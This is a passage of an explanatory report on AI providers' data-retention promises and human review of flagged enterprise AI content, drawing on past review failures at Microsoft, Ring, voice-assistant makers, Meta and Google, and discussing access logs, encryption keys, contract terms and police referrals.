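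According to the autumn text of AWS's abuse-detection page, Bedrock customers eligible for EFS have zero retention through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS plans to let customers use their own encryption keys and storage, but a bank shouldn't assume these will be in place automatically if it hasn't set them up by January. The text names only Fable 5 and 5.1, so a customer using Fable 5.2 should ask AWS which date applies.

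### What remains after a "zero" promise

Zero data retention has exceptions at every provider that offers it, and some of them allow people to read content.

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a user submits them. If the scan finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to examine, even under Zero Data Retention, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Private Retention. OpenAI says US law requires it and other frontier providers to report apparent abuse material. On Bedrock, AWS may store and review a flagged image only to decide whether it is abuse material, and may report it to the authorities. In April, AWS's policy mentioned blocking and reporting such images but ruled out human review of any customer content.

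These rules serve an important purpose, and a customer can't expect to negotiate them away, but they can expose innocent material. For example, a hospital might upload a photograph of a rash on a young child's body, and a classifier might mistake it for abuse. Someone outside the hospital would then see a patient's medical photograph despite the hospital's ZDR agreement. The hospital could reduce that risk by allowing only staff who need to upload images to do so, and it should mention this exception to the agreement in its impact assessment.

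The law can also require a provider to keep data. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep chat records that were due for deletion, even some that users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. ZDR therefore protects against such an order much better than a promise to delete after 30 days. A court could still order a customer to hand over logs stored in its own cloud account.

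Many features need to store data to work. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover its Files, Batches or fine-tuning services, so these can store content even for a customer with ZDR enabled. Its older Assistants service keeps objects until the customer deletes them. Even features that qualify for ZDR may keep temporary data, such as encrypted cache files stored for up to 24 hours. A developer could send the merger memo safely through one part of the API, then upload it to another that stores it for months.

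At Anthropic, the choice of product matters just as much. Anthropic's ZDR agreements cover certain products, including the Messages API and, on Enterprise plans, its coding assistant, Claude Code. The standard Enterprise plan doesn't include ZDR for Claude Code, so Anthropic has to enable it separately. The Claude chat application for enterprises uses standard retention. A bank could truthfully say that it has a ZDR agreement with Anthropic while most of its staff use a product that the agreement doesn't cover.

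Anthropic's ZDR agreements also allow it to store content when it needs to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm". Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results, which can show that an account triggered a warning even if the text is gone.

### How long flagged content lasts

If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its help page. Press reports in June also gave the two-year figure. The help page covers commercial products, so these periods aren't limited to consumer accounts.

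An automated flag can start the two-year period without a person confirming it. In the earlier bank example, the first classifier wrongly flagged about 8,400 interactions a month. If Anthropic stored each of those for two years, it would eventually hold about 200,000 innocent interactions from the bank. If it stored only the 168 a month that remained flagged after the second check, it would hold about 4,000. The customer needs to know which kind of flag starts the two years, and whether clearing the flag ends them.

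Feedback can create another long-lived copy. If an employee clicks the thumbs-down button because a summary of the hospital thread is too long, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. A firm that handles clients' secrets should tell its staff not to send feedback on confidential conversations.

### Questions for the contract

A buyer should get written answers to the following questions, either in the contract or in a document that the contract makes binding:

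- **Which products, models and features does the promise cover?** The answer should name them, and should state what happens when the provider releases a new model or the customer's staff turn on a new feature.
- **What can lead to a person reading our content?** "After a flag" is a clear answer if the contract also explains what counts as a flag. "For example, after a flag" leaves the other reasons open.
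- **Whose staff would read it?** The provider, the cloud host and an outside moderation company may each have different rights, and the answer can change if the customer buys the same model elsewhere.
- **What is the longest you can keep it?** The customer needs separate limits for ordinary content, flagged content, cleared flags and classifier scores.
- **Which exceptions apply even under ZDR?** The provider should list them, including images, legal orders and misuse, and state which of them allow human reading.
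- **Can you change these terms during the contract?** A help page that the provider can edit alone is a weak basis for a promise to the customer's own clients.
- **What happens if we refuse a change?** The customer should be able to stay on an older model for a reasonable period, or leave without a penalty.

The right to refuse a change is worth the most effort in negotiation, because without it a provider can later replace favourable terms on every other point. A suitable clause could read: "The provider will not introduce human review, or extend the storage of customer content, without 60 days' written notice. During that time the customer may end the contract without charge." A provider will probably want an exception for emergencies and legal orders. The customer could accept one if it covers only the affected account, ends on a fixed date and requires the provider to disclose afterwards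 what its staff read, unless the law forbids disclosure.

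## What human review of messages, recordings and posts has taught

Contract limits on human review depend on the provider's internal controls, which customers can rarely inspect. There is better evidence of how such controls work in older services such as email, home cameras and voice assistants, because journalists, regulators and courts have exposed several failures in detail.

### Microsoft's search of a Hotmail account

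In 2012, Microsoft suspected that a blogger had received stolen Microsoft code, so its investigators read the blogger's Hotmail emails and instant messages. The search led them to a Microsoft software architect in Lebanon, and the company passed the case to the FBI in July 2013, according to NDTV's *Microsoft reverses, vows not to snoop on emails*.

Microsoft's terms of service allowed the search. When the press reported it in March 2014, the company explained in *Strengthening our policies for investigations* (2014) that courts don't issue orders for a company to search its own servers. A separate legal team had checked the evidence first, but it also worked for Microsoft, the alleged victim, and nobody outside the company had to approve the search.

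Microsoft first promised to submit the evidence in any future case to a former federal judge, and to publish how many accounts it searched. Eight days later, it went further and promised that if it suspected someone of using its services to trade in property stolen from Microsoft, it would refer the case to the police instead of searching the customer's content itself.

That promise covers only theft from Microsoft, so it doesn't stop the company's staff from reviewing flagged AI prompts. The conflict of interest can still arise with AI. For example, Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 screen for attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. A customer that builds AI products could reasonably object to Anthropic's staff deciding alone whether to open its prompts on that suspicion, and could ask for an outside lawyer to approve such reviews, as Microsoft first proposed.

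### Ring's staff and customers' cameras

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, in 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, including those from bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring banned misuse in its handbook and made employees sign an agreement not to misuse data, but it gave no privacy training before May 2018.

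In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of video recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the report seriously only after seeing that all the videos were of "pretty girls".

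Ring then restricted access in stages, and the FTC describes further misconduct after each one:

| Date | New restriction | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Support agents needed the customer's consent, but many other staff kept full access | In January 2018, an employee looked up a colleague by her email address and watched her videos |
| February 2018 | Engineers needed a business reason | In May 2018, an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings |
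| February 2019 | Most staff needed the customer's consent | A whistleblower alleged that an employee had watched people through cameras he gave them until September 2019 |

These are the FTC's allegations, and its proposed order included $5.8 million in refunds, PhillyVoice reported. According to the complaint, Ring did not track who watched what before February 2019, so it couldn't tell how many other employees had done the same. A provider's statement that it knows of no improper access is therefore worth little unless the provider also explains how it checks for such access.

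The supervisor's first reaction shows a second weakness. Ring's engineers didn't need a particular case to open a video, so a long list of viewed accounts looked like ordinary work. If AI reviewers can open only the interactions attached to a flag, browsing is harder to do and much easier to notice.

### Contractors listening to voice assistants

In 2019, journalists reported that people were listening to recordings from Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. They listened to check how well the software understood speech, not to look for misuse. Apple had hundreds of contractors doing this, according to Bloomberg News' *Apple apologizes over Siri privacy, will no longer retain audio recordings* (2019). Consumer Reports quoted The Guardian's finding that the contractors heard medical information, drug deals and couples having sex.

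Apple reported in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) that it had sampled less than 0.2% of Siri requests for human review. Even so, 0.2% of a billion requests would be two million recordings. Apple labelled the recordings with a random identifier instead of the user's Apple ID, but this would not have protected a patient whose name a doctor said aloud.

The assistants sometimes mistook ordinary speech for a command such as "Hey Google" and recorded people who had never meant to use them. Flagging an innocent prompt by mistake is similar, because a software error again gives a stranger access to private material.

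A Dutch-language reviewer at Google gave more than 1,000 recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, according to National Law Review. The Hamburg data-protection commissioner began an urgent procedure to ban human review of recordings for three months, the longest the GDPR allows for such a measure. Google suspended human evaluation across the EU before he could issue an order, according to The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019). He also urged Apple and Amazon to check their procedures, according to Fortune (2019).

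Apple suspended its programme worldwide and apologised. It stopped keeping audio by default, asked users to opt in, and allowed only its own employees to listen, though it still used computer-generated transcripts. Amazon made a smaller change by letting users opt out, as *Apple Apologizes for Letting Contractors Listen to Siri Recordings* describes.

The lawsuits took much longer to settle. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in December 2024 and Google $68 million in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing. Levine (2026), in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*, reported an estimate of $32 to $80 per device and a final approval hearing set for October 1. The Google case was about accidental recordings and targeted advertising, so the settlement offers little evidence on whether human listening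 was lawful in itself.

Asking users to opt in to human review works for product improvement, because the company can learn from whoever agrees, but not for detecting misuse, since a person planning an attack would refuse.

### Meta's chatbot and smart glasses

Contractors who read conversations with Meta's chatbot to improve it told Business Insider in 2025 that they saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that users also sent explicit photos. Two of the four contractors who spoke to Business Insider had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

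The four contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Their recollections are weak evidence, but if they are accurate, other companies were already removing more personal data before review. Meta told Smith that it deliberately limits what contractors see, but that people working on personalisation may see some personal information under its published terms. It announced no changes.

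In a 2026 case, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, told two Swedish newspapers that they labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses showing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. One worker doubted that the users understood this, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the plaintiffs in a US lawsuit had extended their complaint to bystanders whom the glasses recorded. Like the nurse in the hospital's email thread, these bystanders had not accepted any terms.

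Meta ended Sama's contract about two months after the reports, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the 1,108 workers got six days' notice and that regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. The timing doesn't prove that Meta was retaliating, but other outsourced reviewers may conclude that speaking up is dangerous.

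Strict secrecy would have prevented the Dutch reviewer's leak, but the public learned about most of these programmes from reviewers who disclosed them. A customer could ask its provider to let outsourced reviewers report problems to someone independent of both the provider and the reviewers' employer, without revealing the content they reviewed.

### How moderation teams organise the work

Social-media companies have the most experience with large-scale human review. Their software usually sorts flagged items by subject and language into specialist queues. Google, for instance, uses trained specialist teams for child sexual abuse. Separate queues limit how many people see each kind of material, but the specialists who review the worst material see a lot of it.

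Moderation tools can also blur an image, remove its colour or mute a video until the moderator chooses to see or hear more. Blurring works because the moderator can often still tell what the image shows. Blurring an email makes it unreadable, so tools for reviewing text have to use other methods.

Outsourcing companies do much of this review. In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton described a site in Phoenix that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. Moderators had to leave their phones in lockers and could not have pens or paper at their desks, which made it harder to copy a user's details. Such rules would do little to protect the name of a merger target, which a reviewer could easily remember.

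Each moderator in Phoenix made about 1,500 decisions a week. A second worker re-checked 50 or 60 of them, and Facebook's own employees re-checked some of the second worker's decisions. The target was 95% accuracy. With so few checks, a moderator who is right 95% of the time could score anywhere from 89% to 100% in a given week. The scores are therefore better for judging a team than an individual. Another person also sees the material at each re-check.

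### How often reviewers are wrong

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. He said most of these mistakes came from misapplying the rules, and fewer from disagreement about what the rules should be.

People also disagree about what counts as a violation. In a 2017 study of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had about ten crowd workers judge whether each comment was a personal attack. Agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Trained reviewers with a detailed policy should do better than crowd workers.

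At the bank in the earlier example, 168 innocent items and about 7 real ones reach a reviewer each month. If reviewers misjudged 10% of each, they would wrongly uphold about 17 innocent flags and correctly uphold 6 or 7 real ones, so nearly three-quarters of the "confirmed" cases would be innocent.

If a second reviewer independently checked those 23 or so cases with the same error rate, only about 2 innocent cases would remain flagged, along with about 6 real ones. This would add little privacy loss, since one more person would see only those 23 or so items. It would help much less if both reviewers lacked the same information, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

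### When a person confirms a suspected abuse image

The detection of child sexual abuse images is an unusually good test case for human confirmation because American courts have examined how it works. Google's trained reviewers look at an image and, if they judge it to be abuse, the company stores a digital fingerprint of it called a hash. Software then compares the hashes of users' files with the stored ones. Google reports matches to a national clearing house, which passes them to the police, but Google's staff don't open every file first. Google made 547,875 such reports in 2020.

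The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already opened something, the police generally don't need a warrant to look at what the company saw. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a package that FedEx employees had opened.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and an officer opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction, partly because the officer viewed files that no Google employee had opened and learned more from them than Google had reported.

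According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), three federal appeals courts require a warrant even for an exact match and two don't. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in July. The software in that case could also flag altered videos or partial matches, which makes it harder to argue that a Google employee had already seen the same content.

Human confirmation of flagged material helps the police, but it can remove the user's protection against a warrantless search. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google's reviewers had opened 31 of 156 flagged files. The court held that a detective needed a warrant for the files they had not opened, though it allowed the later evidence for other reasons. If a provider's reviewer opened a company's confidential document and reported it to the authorities, investigators might argue that they no longer needed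 a warrant to read it.

The court also rejected the argument that users had lost their expectation of privacy because Google had warned in its policy that it might analyse their content. That should reassure business customers whose terms allow scanning. But the judges had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were, even though the whole system starts with their decisions.

Google now has a person check every newly identified image before the company acts, but reviewers have confirmed false alarms. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who photographed their toddlers' genital infections for a doctor in February 2021. Google's software flagged the photos, human reviewers upheld the flags, and Google disabled both accounts.

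The reviewers saw the photos but did not know about the medical appointments that explained them. Google said the reviewers had noticed no rash or redness in the San Francisco pictures. The Houston father showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. The San Francisco police also found that no crime had occurred, and the father there sent Google their report, but Google still refused to restore either man's account.

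In that father's case, Google's staff then looked through his entire collection of family photos, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. They found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google also considered a problem. The father couldn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a family morning he would have wanted to record. A false alarm had led to a much wider search, and Google then cited what it found when defending its decision.

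He also lost his phone number and more than a decade of emails and contacts, so the police investigator couldn't reach him. Neither father got his account back, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. A mother in Colorado recovered hers after four months, once The New York Times had contacted Google.

Google now allows two appeals and lets users add information to the second. Anyone who appeals must agree to a review of their account data, so users may have to show Google more of their data to clear their names. An AI provider could reduce this loss of privacy by accepting evidence from outside the flagged conversation, such as the IT firm's contract with the hospital, before it suspends an account.

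### Harm to the people who review

Some workers who reviewed Alexa recordings heard what they believed was a sexual assault. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Graham Cluley's *Google contractors told to stop listening to conversations*, workers sometimes shared upsetting recordings in an internal chat room to relieve stress. Amazon said it had procedures for such cases, but two employees in Romania said they asked for guidance and were told that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

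The chat room made the privacy problem worse, because distressed reviewers were sharing private recordings with people who had no need to hear them. Counsellors bound by confidentiality would give reviewers a safer way to talk. Reviewers also need clear instructions on what to do when someone appears to be in danger.

Moderating content can cause lasting psychological harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who had developed trauma and other conditions. The case covered more than 10,000 people, and Facebook also agreed to mute videos and show them in black and white by default. In 2024, a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for Sama. That number is alarming, even though these moderators were suing Meta and Sama and so are not a representative sample.

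Even people who only label data can be affected by what they see. Sama's workers on the glasses project said they felt uncomfortable going to work, according to the Swedish reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data*. Reviewers of enterprise AI probably face less discomfort, since most of their false alarms will be material like code and lab results. But the few who check suspected abuse images face the same risk as any other moderator.

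### Where enterprise AI differs

A moderator who reads a public post learns only what anyone else could. Moderation teams can therefore discuss difficult posts in a group and reuse them as training examples with little harm to privacy. If people reviewing enterprise AI interactions did the same with a merger memo, a dozen people would learn about the deal, so the reviewers could practise on invented cases instead.

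Consumers also had almost no bargaining power. Siri's users learned about the listeners from a newspaper and could only accept Apple's new terms or stop using the product. A large bank can negotiate where reviewers work, what they may open and when the provider must report a review. A small firm on standard terms has a position closer to that of Siri's users and, like them, may have to rely on regulators and the press.

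The workloads also differ. A moderator in Phoenix making 1,500 decisions a week had less than two minutes for each, which must have caused some of the mistakes. The bank in the example sends about 175 items a month to human review. A specialist could spend half an hour on each, including time to ask the bank for an explanation, and the work would fill only about half of a full-time job.

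## Controlling reviewer access and handling a flagged case

A reviewer with half an hour for each item has time to judge it carefully, but also to look at material unrelated to the flag. Providers therefore limit who can review, what a reviewer can open and how long the material stays available. Microsoft has publicly described its controls for the models it hosts itself on Foundry, and Anthropic published a description of its own in June 2026, when it introduced its 30-day rule.

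### Before a reviewer opens anything

Under a need-to-know rule, only people whose job is to review flags can ask to see content. This keeps out engineers and support staff who might look up a customer out of curiosity, as Ring's employees did. By default, nobody at Anthropic, including its approved reviewers, can read retained conversations. A customer should ask how many reviewers there are and how quickly they lose access when they change jobs. The rule can't stop reviewers from misusing the access their job requires.

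Vetting deals with part of that risk. Background checks can screen out people with a record of fraud, and conflict-of-interest checks can keep a merger memo away from a reviewer whose sister works for a rival bank. Neither helps much with an honest recruit who falls into debt three years later.

Reviewer location matters mainly for data-transfer law and for which governments can demand the material. It does not affect how likely reviewers are to gossip about what they read. Microsoft uses reviewers in the European Economic Area for deployments there. It also stores content held for review in the customer's chosen region, even for "Global" deployments, whose prompts it may process anywhere. A Frankfurt bank's prompts could therefore be processed on another continent while the flagged copies stayed in Europe.

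Microsoft's locked-down workstations make it harder for malicious software to steal a reviewer's login or record the screen, but a reviewer can still photograph the screen with a phone.

### Opening one record

Even approved reviewers don't need permanent access to content. With just-in-time access, a reviewer requests permission to open a particular record, and that permission soon expires. At Microsoft, a team manager has to approve the request, so someone who steals a reviewer's password still has to convince the manager.

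Approval protects less well when there are many requests. The bank in the earlier example sends about eight items to human review each working day, which a manager could check properly. A provider with a thousand such customers would need 8,000 approvals a day, and its managers would probably start approving requests without reading them. Software could reject any request without an open flag, leaving managers more time for the unusual ones.

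A reviewer who can look up content only by request ID, as at Microsoft, can't search for a colleague's name or browse a customer's prompts. But a single request can be as large as the hospital thread, so the review tool should also let a reviewer open parts of a request separately.

Blocking downloads, copying and printing makes it harder for a reviewer to take a document away, although they may still remember what it says. It also prevents accidents. TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak* reports that a contractor mistakenly sent a file of Anthropic's customer information to an outsider in January 2024. The file didn't come from misuse review, but a reviewer could make the same mistake with a merger memo. Neither company's help pages mention blocking export, so a customer would need to ask about it.

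### After the reading

Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers "cannot suppress or modify", which deters snooping and makes it hard to hide. That restriction applies to reviewers, so customers may also want to ask whether the engineers who maintain the log could change it. Anthropic's Trust Center, where it keeps security documents for customers, includes a white paper on retained data. Forrester reports that the paper covers when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days, and that Anthropic promises to use the data only for safety.

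A log is of little use unless somebody outside the review team reads it. An auditor could look for content that a reviewer opened without a flag, or for a reviewer who repeatedly opens the same customer's content. The auditor could do most of this from the log alone, without rereading the confidential material. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their newer monitoring systems in the summer, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted at the time that neither had published an independent audit of its system's design.

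Automatic deletion limits what a later intruder can steal or a court can demand. But reviewers mostly read flagged content, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years, so a provider needs a separate deadline that starts when a reviewer clears the flag. In the bank example, deleting each innocent item a week after clearing it would leave about 40 in storage at any time, rather than about 4,000.

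### What customers can verify from access logs

Some customers can see for themselves when a person at the provider opens their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a record that eligible organisations can receive on request. The company's example of an entry includes these fields:

| Field | Example | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| `accessed_at` | June 8, 2026, 17:12:06 UTC | When someone opened the content |
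| `resource_details.id` | `msg_1234ABCD` | Which message it was |
| `accessor_department` | Safeguards | Which team opened it |
| `reason_code` | `safety_review` | It was part of a safety or usage-policy investigation |
| `actor` | No email address | Nothing about which employee it was |

The message ID is the most useful field, but only if the customer has saved it. Anthropic returns each response's message ID with the response, so the IT firm can store it alongside the engineer's name and the client's. When an entry arrives, the firm can find the exact request and tell the hospital which emails were in it, even if the reviewer cleared the flag.

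The entry can take up to two business days to appear. If a contract requires the firm to report every outside reading within 24 hours, it could miss the deadline before learning of the reading. The missing name is also a problem, particularly for a bank that must list everyone with inside information.

The record covers only Anthropic's main API, Claude Code used with an API key, and Claude Platform on AWS. It excludes the Claude chat application for enterprises, Foundry, and Bedrock, and it isn't available to companies that build Claude into a service for their own users. A bank whose staff mostly use the chat application could therefore see an empty record while reviewers were reading its conversations.

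Google offers similar logs for its cloud services. They include details such as the location of the employee who acted, which would help a European customer check whether anyone outside Europe had opened its data. Google's *Access Transparency* lists Gmail, Drive and Docs among the Workspace services that produce these logs.

### Checking that nobody has changed the log

Anthropic is also testing a way for customers to check that it hasn't altered their access records. It adds each entry to an append-only log, so it can't change old entries without detection. In a typical design, the operator computes a short fingerprint of the whole log and signs it. Changing any entry would change the fingerprint. A customer that saved yesterday's fingerprint can ask for mathematical proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, and that a particular entry is included.

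These proofs would expose an entry that Anthropic deleted or rewrote after logging it, but they can't reveal that an employee read a conversation if Anthropic never recorded it, for instance because the employee used a tool that doesn't write to the log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* likewise separates checks on the log's operator from checks on whether the entries are safe to rely on. An outside auditor could test for missing entries by asking Anthropic's staff to open 50 invented conversations in various ways, then counting how many appeared in the log.

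The meaning of the entries can change as well. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the company extended storage of a customer's content only after a person had viewed it. By late October, automated systems could also extend storage. A customer that still searched only for human access, and not for the separate `cmek_preserve` entries, would miss some of these extensions.

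### What a customer-managed key can do

A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer creates in its own cloud account and lets the provider use. Anthropic encrypts stored content with this key and needs it to read the content. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic loses that access within about an hour, according to its *Customer-managed encryption keys*.

The key protects against someone who steals the stored files without access to the key, and against a provider that keeps data after the contract ends. While the key is active, it doesn't keep out reviewers, because Anthropic can decrypt the content for an approved reviewer as it does for any other purpose. A customer could stop a particular review only by disabling the key, which would also cut off access to everything else the key protects.

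Customers should think carefully before adding an encryption key, since they can't remove or replace it. It protects only data written after it takes effect. On the Claude developer platform, a workspace with a key also has to retain data, so a customer that currently stores nothing there would have to start storing data in order to encrypt it. In June, Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* listed audit logs among the records the key doesn't encrypt, so that customers could still read them after revoking it.

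The customer's cloud account can record each time Anthropic uses the key. On Google Cloud, these logs are off by default, according to Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS*. They also don't reliably show when a person has read the data, because Anthropic's systems hold keys in memory for short periods and may decrypt several items after a single request. The access log shows this better. But according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, a key can cover a team's chats, projects and files, and the access log doesn't cover the enterprise chat application. A customer may therefore be able to control the key to its chats without being able to find out who has read them.

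In rare cases, such as when a review confirms severely harmful content, Anthropic re-encrypts the content with a key other than the customer's. This is reasonable, because otherwise a customer that had planned an attack could destroy the evidence by disabling its key. But the customer then loses control of the content most likely to cause a dispute. The customer can at least see from the `cmek_preserve` entry that this has happened.

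### One flag from alert to closure

Even with these controls, the reviewer must decide how much of a record to open. Suppose the engineer's request about the hospital is flagged for attack code, and a second automated check also flags it. The reviewer starts with the signal, which gives the category, the severity and the number of earlier flags on the account. It shows six similar flags that week, so the case warrants prompt review.

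The reviewer then opens the passage that triggered the flag, 40 lines of the intruder's script, which look like an attack. The reviewer should open the engineer's ten-word request next, before the emails, because it shows what the engineer wanted and the emails mostly concern other people. The engineer asked for a summary of a thread about an incident, which suggests defensive work.

An intruder using the engineer's account could have typed the same words, so the reviewer records a reason and opens the email that came with the script. In it, the hospital's IT manager asks the firm to find out what the script did. That request is enough to clear the flag, and nobody has read the lawyer's advice or the remark about the nurse's divorce.

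The provider's own log of this case could look like this:

| Time | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:15 | Reviewer 12 | Requests flagged passage; reason: decide whether code is for an attack |
| Monday 10:21 | Manager 3 | Approves one passage for 30 minutes |
| Monday 10:31 | Reviewer 12 | Opens user's typed request; reason: purpose of code unclear |
| Monday 10:34 | Reviewer 12 | Requests one email; reason: confirm user is authorised |
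| Monday 10:38 | Manager 3 | Approves one email for 30 minutes |
| Monday 10:46 | Reviewer 12 | Clears flag as incident response |
| Monday 14:05 | Reviewer 5 | Agrees after reading the same three items |
| Monday 14:10 | System | Notifies customer |
| Next Monday 14:10 | System | Deletes all review copies |

The log entries contain no names or quotations from the thread because the log will remain after the content is deleted. Anthropic keeps its customers' activity records for six years. An entry such as "clears flag, nurse was distracted by her divorce" would preserve a detail that the provider had promised to delete.

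Reviewer 5 should decide before seeing Reviewer 12's conclusion, since people tend to agree with a colleague who has already decided. Every decision to restrict a customer needs this second check. Checking a sample of cleared flags would probably be enough, because each extra reading also reduces privacy.

Microsoft emails a customer when it has confirmed enough abuse to act. A customer with confidential data also needs to know about flags that a reviewer cleared. The notice could give the message ID, the category, how much the reviewer opened and the result. The provider should send it to the customer's named security contact, because an intruder may control the engineer's mailbox.

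If the reviewer had upheld the flag, the firm would need to know which request was flagged and which rule it had broken. A different reviewer should hear the appeal and accept evidence such as the firm's contract with the hospital. The provider shouldn't use the appeal as a reason to search the rest of the account, as happened to the father whose family photos Google examined. In the meantime, the provider could block attack code and leave the rest of the assistant running, so a wrong decision wouldn't halt the hospital's recovery.

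If a flag is cleared, the provider should delete the evidence after a week, which gives the customer time to ask questions. If it is upheld, the provider should keep the evidence until the appeal period has passed, then delete it unless the law requires it to keep a copy.

### Measuring whether the process works

A provider can report how many items its reviewers open for each confirmed case. This figure is useful but easy to misread, because it can rise when decisions improve. With the 10% error rate used earlier, one reviewer working alone would open about 175 of the bank's items a month and uphold about 23 flags, or one for every 7 or 8 items. Most of those 23 would be false alarms. A second reviewer would reduce the upheld flags to 7 or 8, raising the ratio to about 23 items per case. The provider should therefore also report how often the second reviewer disagrees with the first.

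Several other measures would show a customer whether the controls work in practice:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time from clearing a flag to deletion, typical and longest | A good typical time, but some items that stay for months |
| Share of cases in which the reviewer opened more than the first excerpt | Nearly all of them |
| Items opened without an open flag | Any without a documented exception |
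| Access requests that managers refused | None for several months |
| Appeals that succeeded | None, or most of them |
| Readings that appear in the provider's log but not in the customer's | Any within the products covered |

Small customers can easily misread these figures. If a firm has three flags a year, one successful appeal makes the rate 33%. Combined figures for all customers would be more informative, as long as the provider didn't hide a badly handled group inside the average.

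### When a reviewer finds legal advice

In the merger case, the flagged test code was part of a memo from the bank's law firm. A reviewer who recognises legal advice should immediately stop, close the record and log only "possible privileged material". A lawyer not involved in enforcement can then ask the bank to explain the code, or decide that someone must read a little more. American prosecutors use a similar arrangement, called a filter team, when they seize files that may contain legal advice.

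Stopping the review early may not save the privilege. Under Judge Rakoff's reasoning in *Heppner*, the bank would have lost it when the in-house lawyer pasted in the memo. The federal evidence rule that protects some accidental disclosures wouldn't help, because it covers only those made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. Still, stopping limits how much the reviewer can repeat, and it helps the bank argue that both companies treated the memo as confidential. The contract can support that argument by stating that neither side intends review to waive privilege, although a court wouldn't have to accept the statement.

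An attacker could exploit this procedure by writing "privileged and confidential" at the top of every prompt, so the lawyer has to resolve the flag and can't close it just because of the label.

### Threats to life and referral to the police

A reviewer may also find what looks like a plan to kill someone. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sends conversations about harming others to a small team of trained reviewers, and that it may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

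A case in Canada shows how hard it is to judge whether a threat is imminent. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a person in British Columbia over content about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company concluded that the threat was not credible and imminent. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for telling the police, so that a conversation no longer had to reveal the target, method and time of an attack. It told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new rules.

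The old threshold was too strict to catch someone who planned violence without announcing a date. But the case can't show how loose the new one should be. That depends on how many other banned accounts contained similar material but no violence followed, since each referral could bring armed police to an innocent person's door. OpenAI would need to publish that number before outsiders could judge the tradeoff.

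Some false alarms are specific to workplace conversations. An HR officer might paste in an employee's threatening email to ask for advice, and a careless reviewer could report the officer. The reviewer should establish who wrote the threat and whether it is current, then pass the case to someone on call who can decide within minutes. The customer may know where the people involved are and can often warn them fastest. The provider should go straight to the police if contacting the customer would cause delay or alert the person making the threat.

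The US Stored Communications Act allows the providers it covers to disclose communications to the authorities if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The GDPR also recognises protecting someone's life as a legal basis for processing personal data. Neither justifies handing over a whole conversation history. The police need the threat, the identity of the person who made it and anything that helps them find that person or the target. The provider should log what it sent and tell the customer once this would no longer endanger anyone.

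### Court orders that stop deletion

A court can order a provider to keep data that its deletion schedule would remove. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper wanted to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles and worried that deletion would destroy the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

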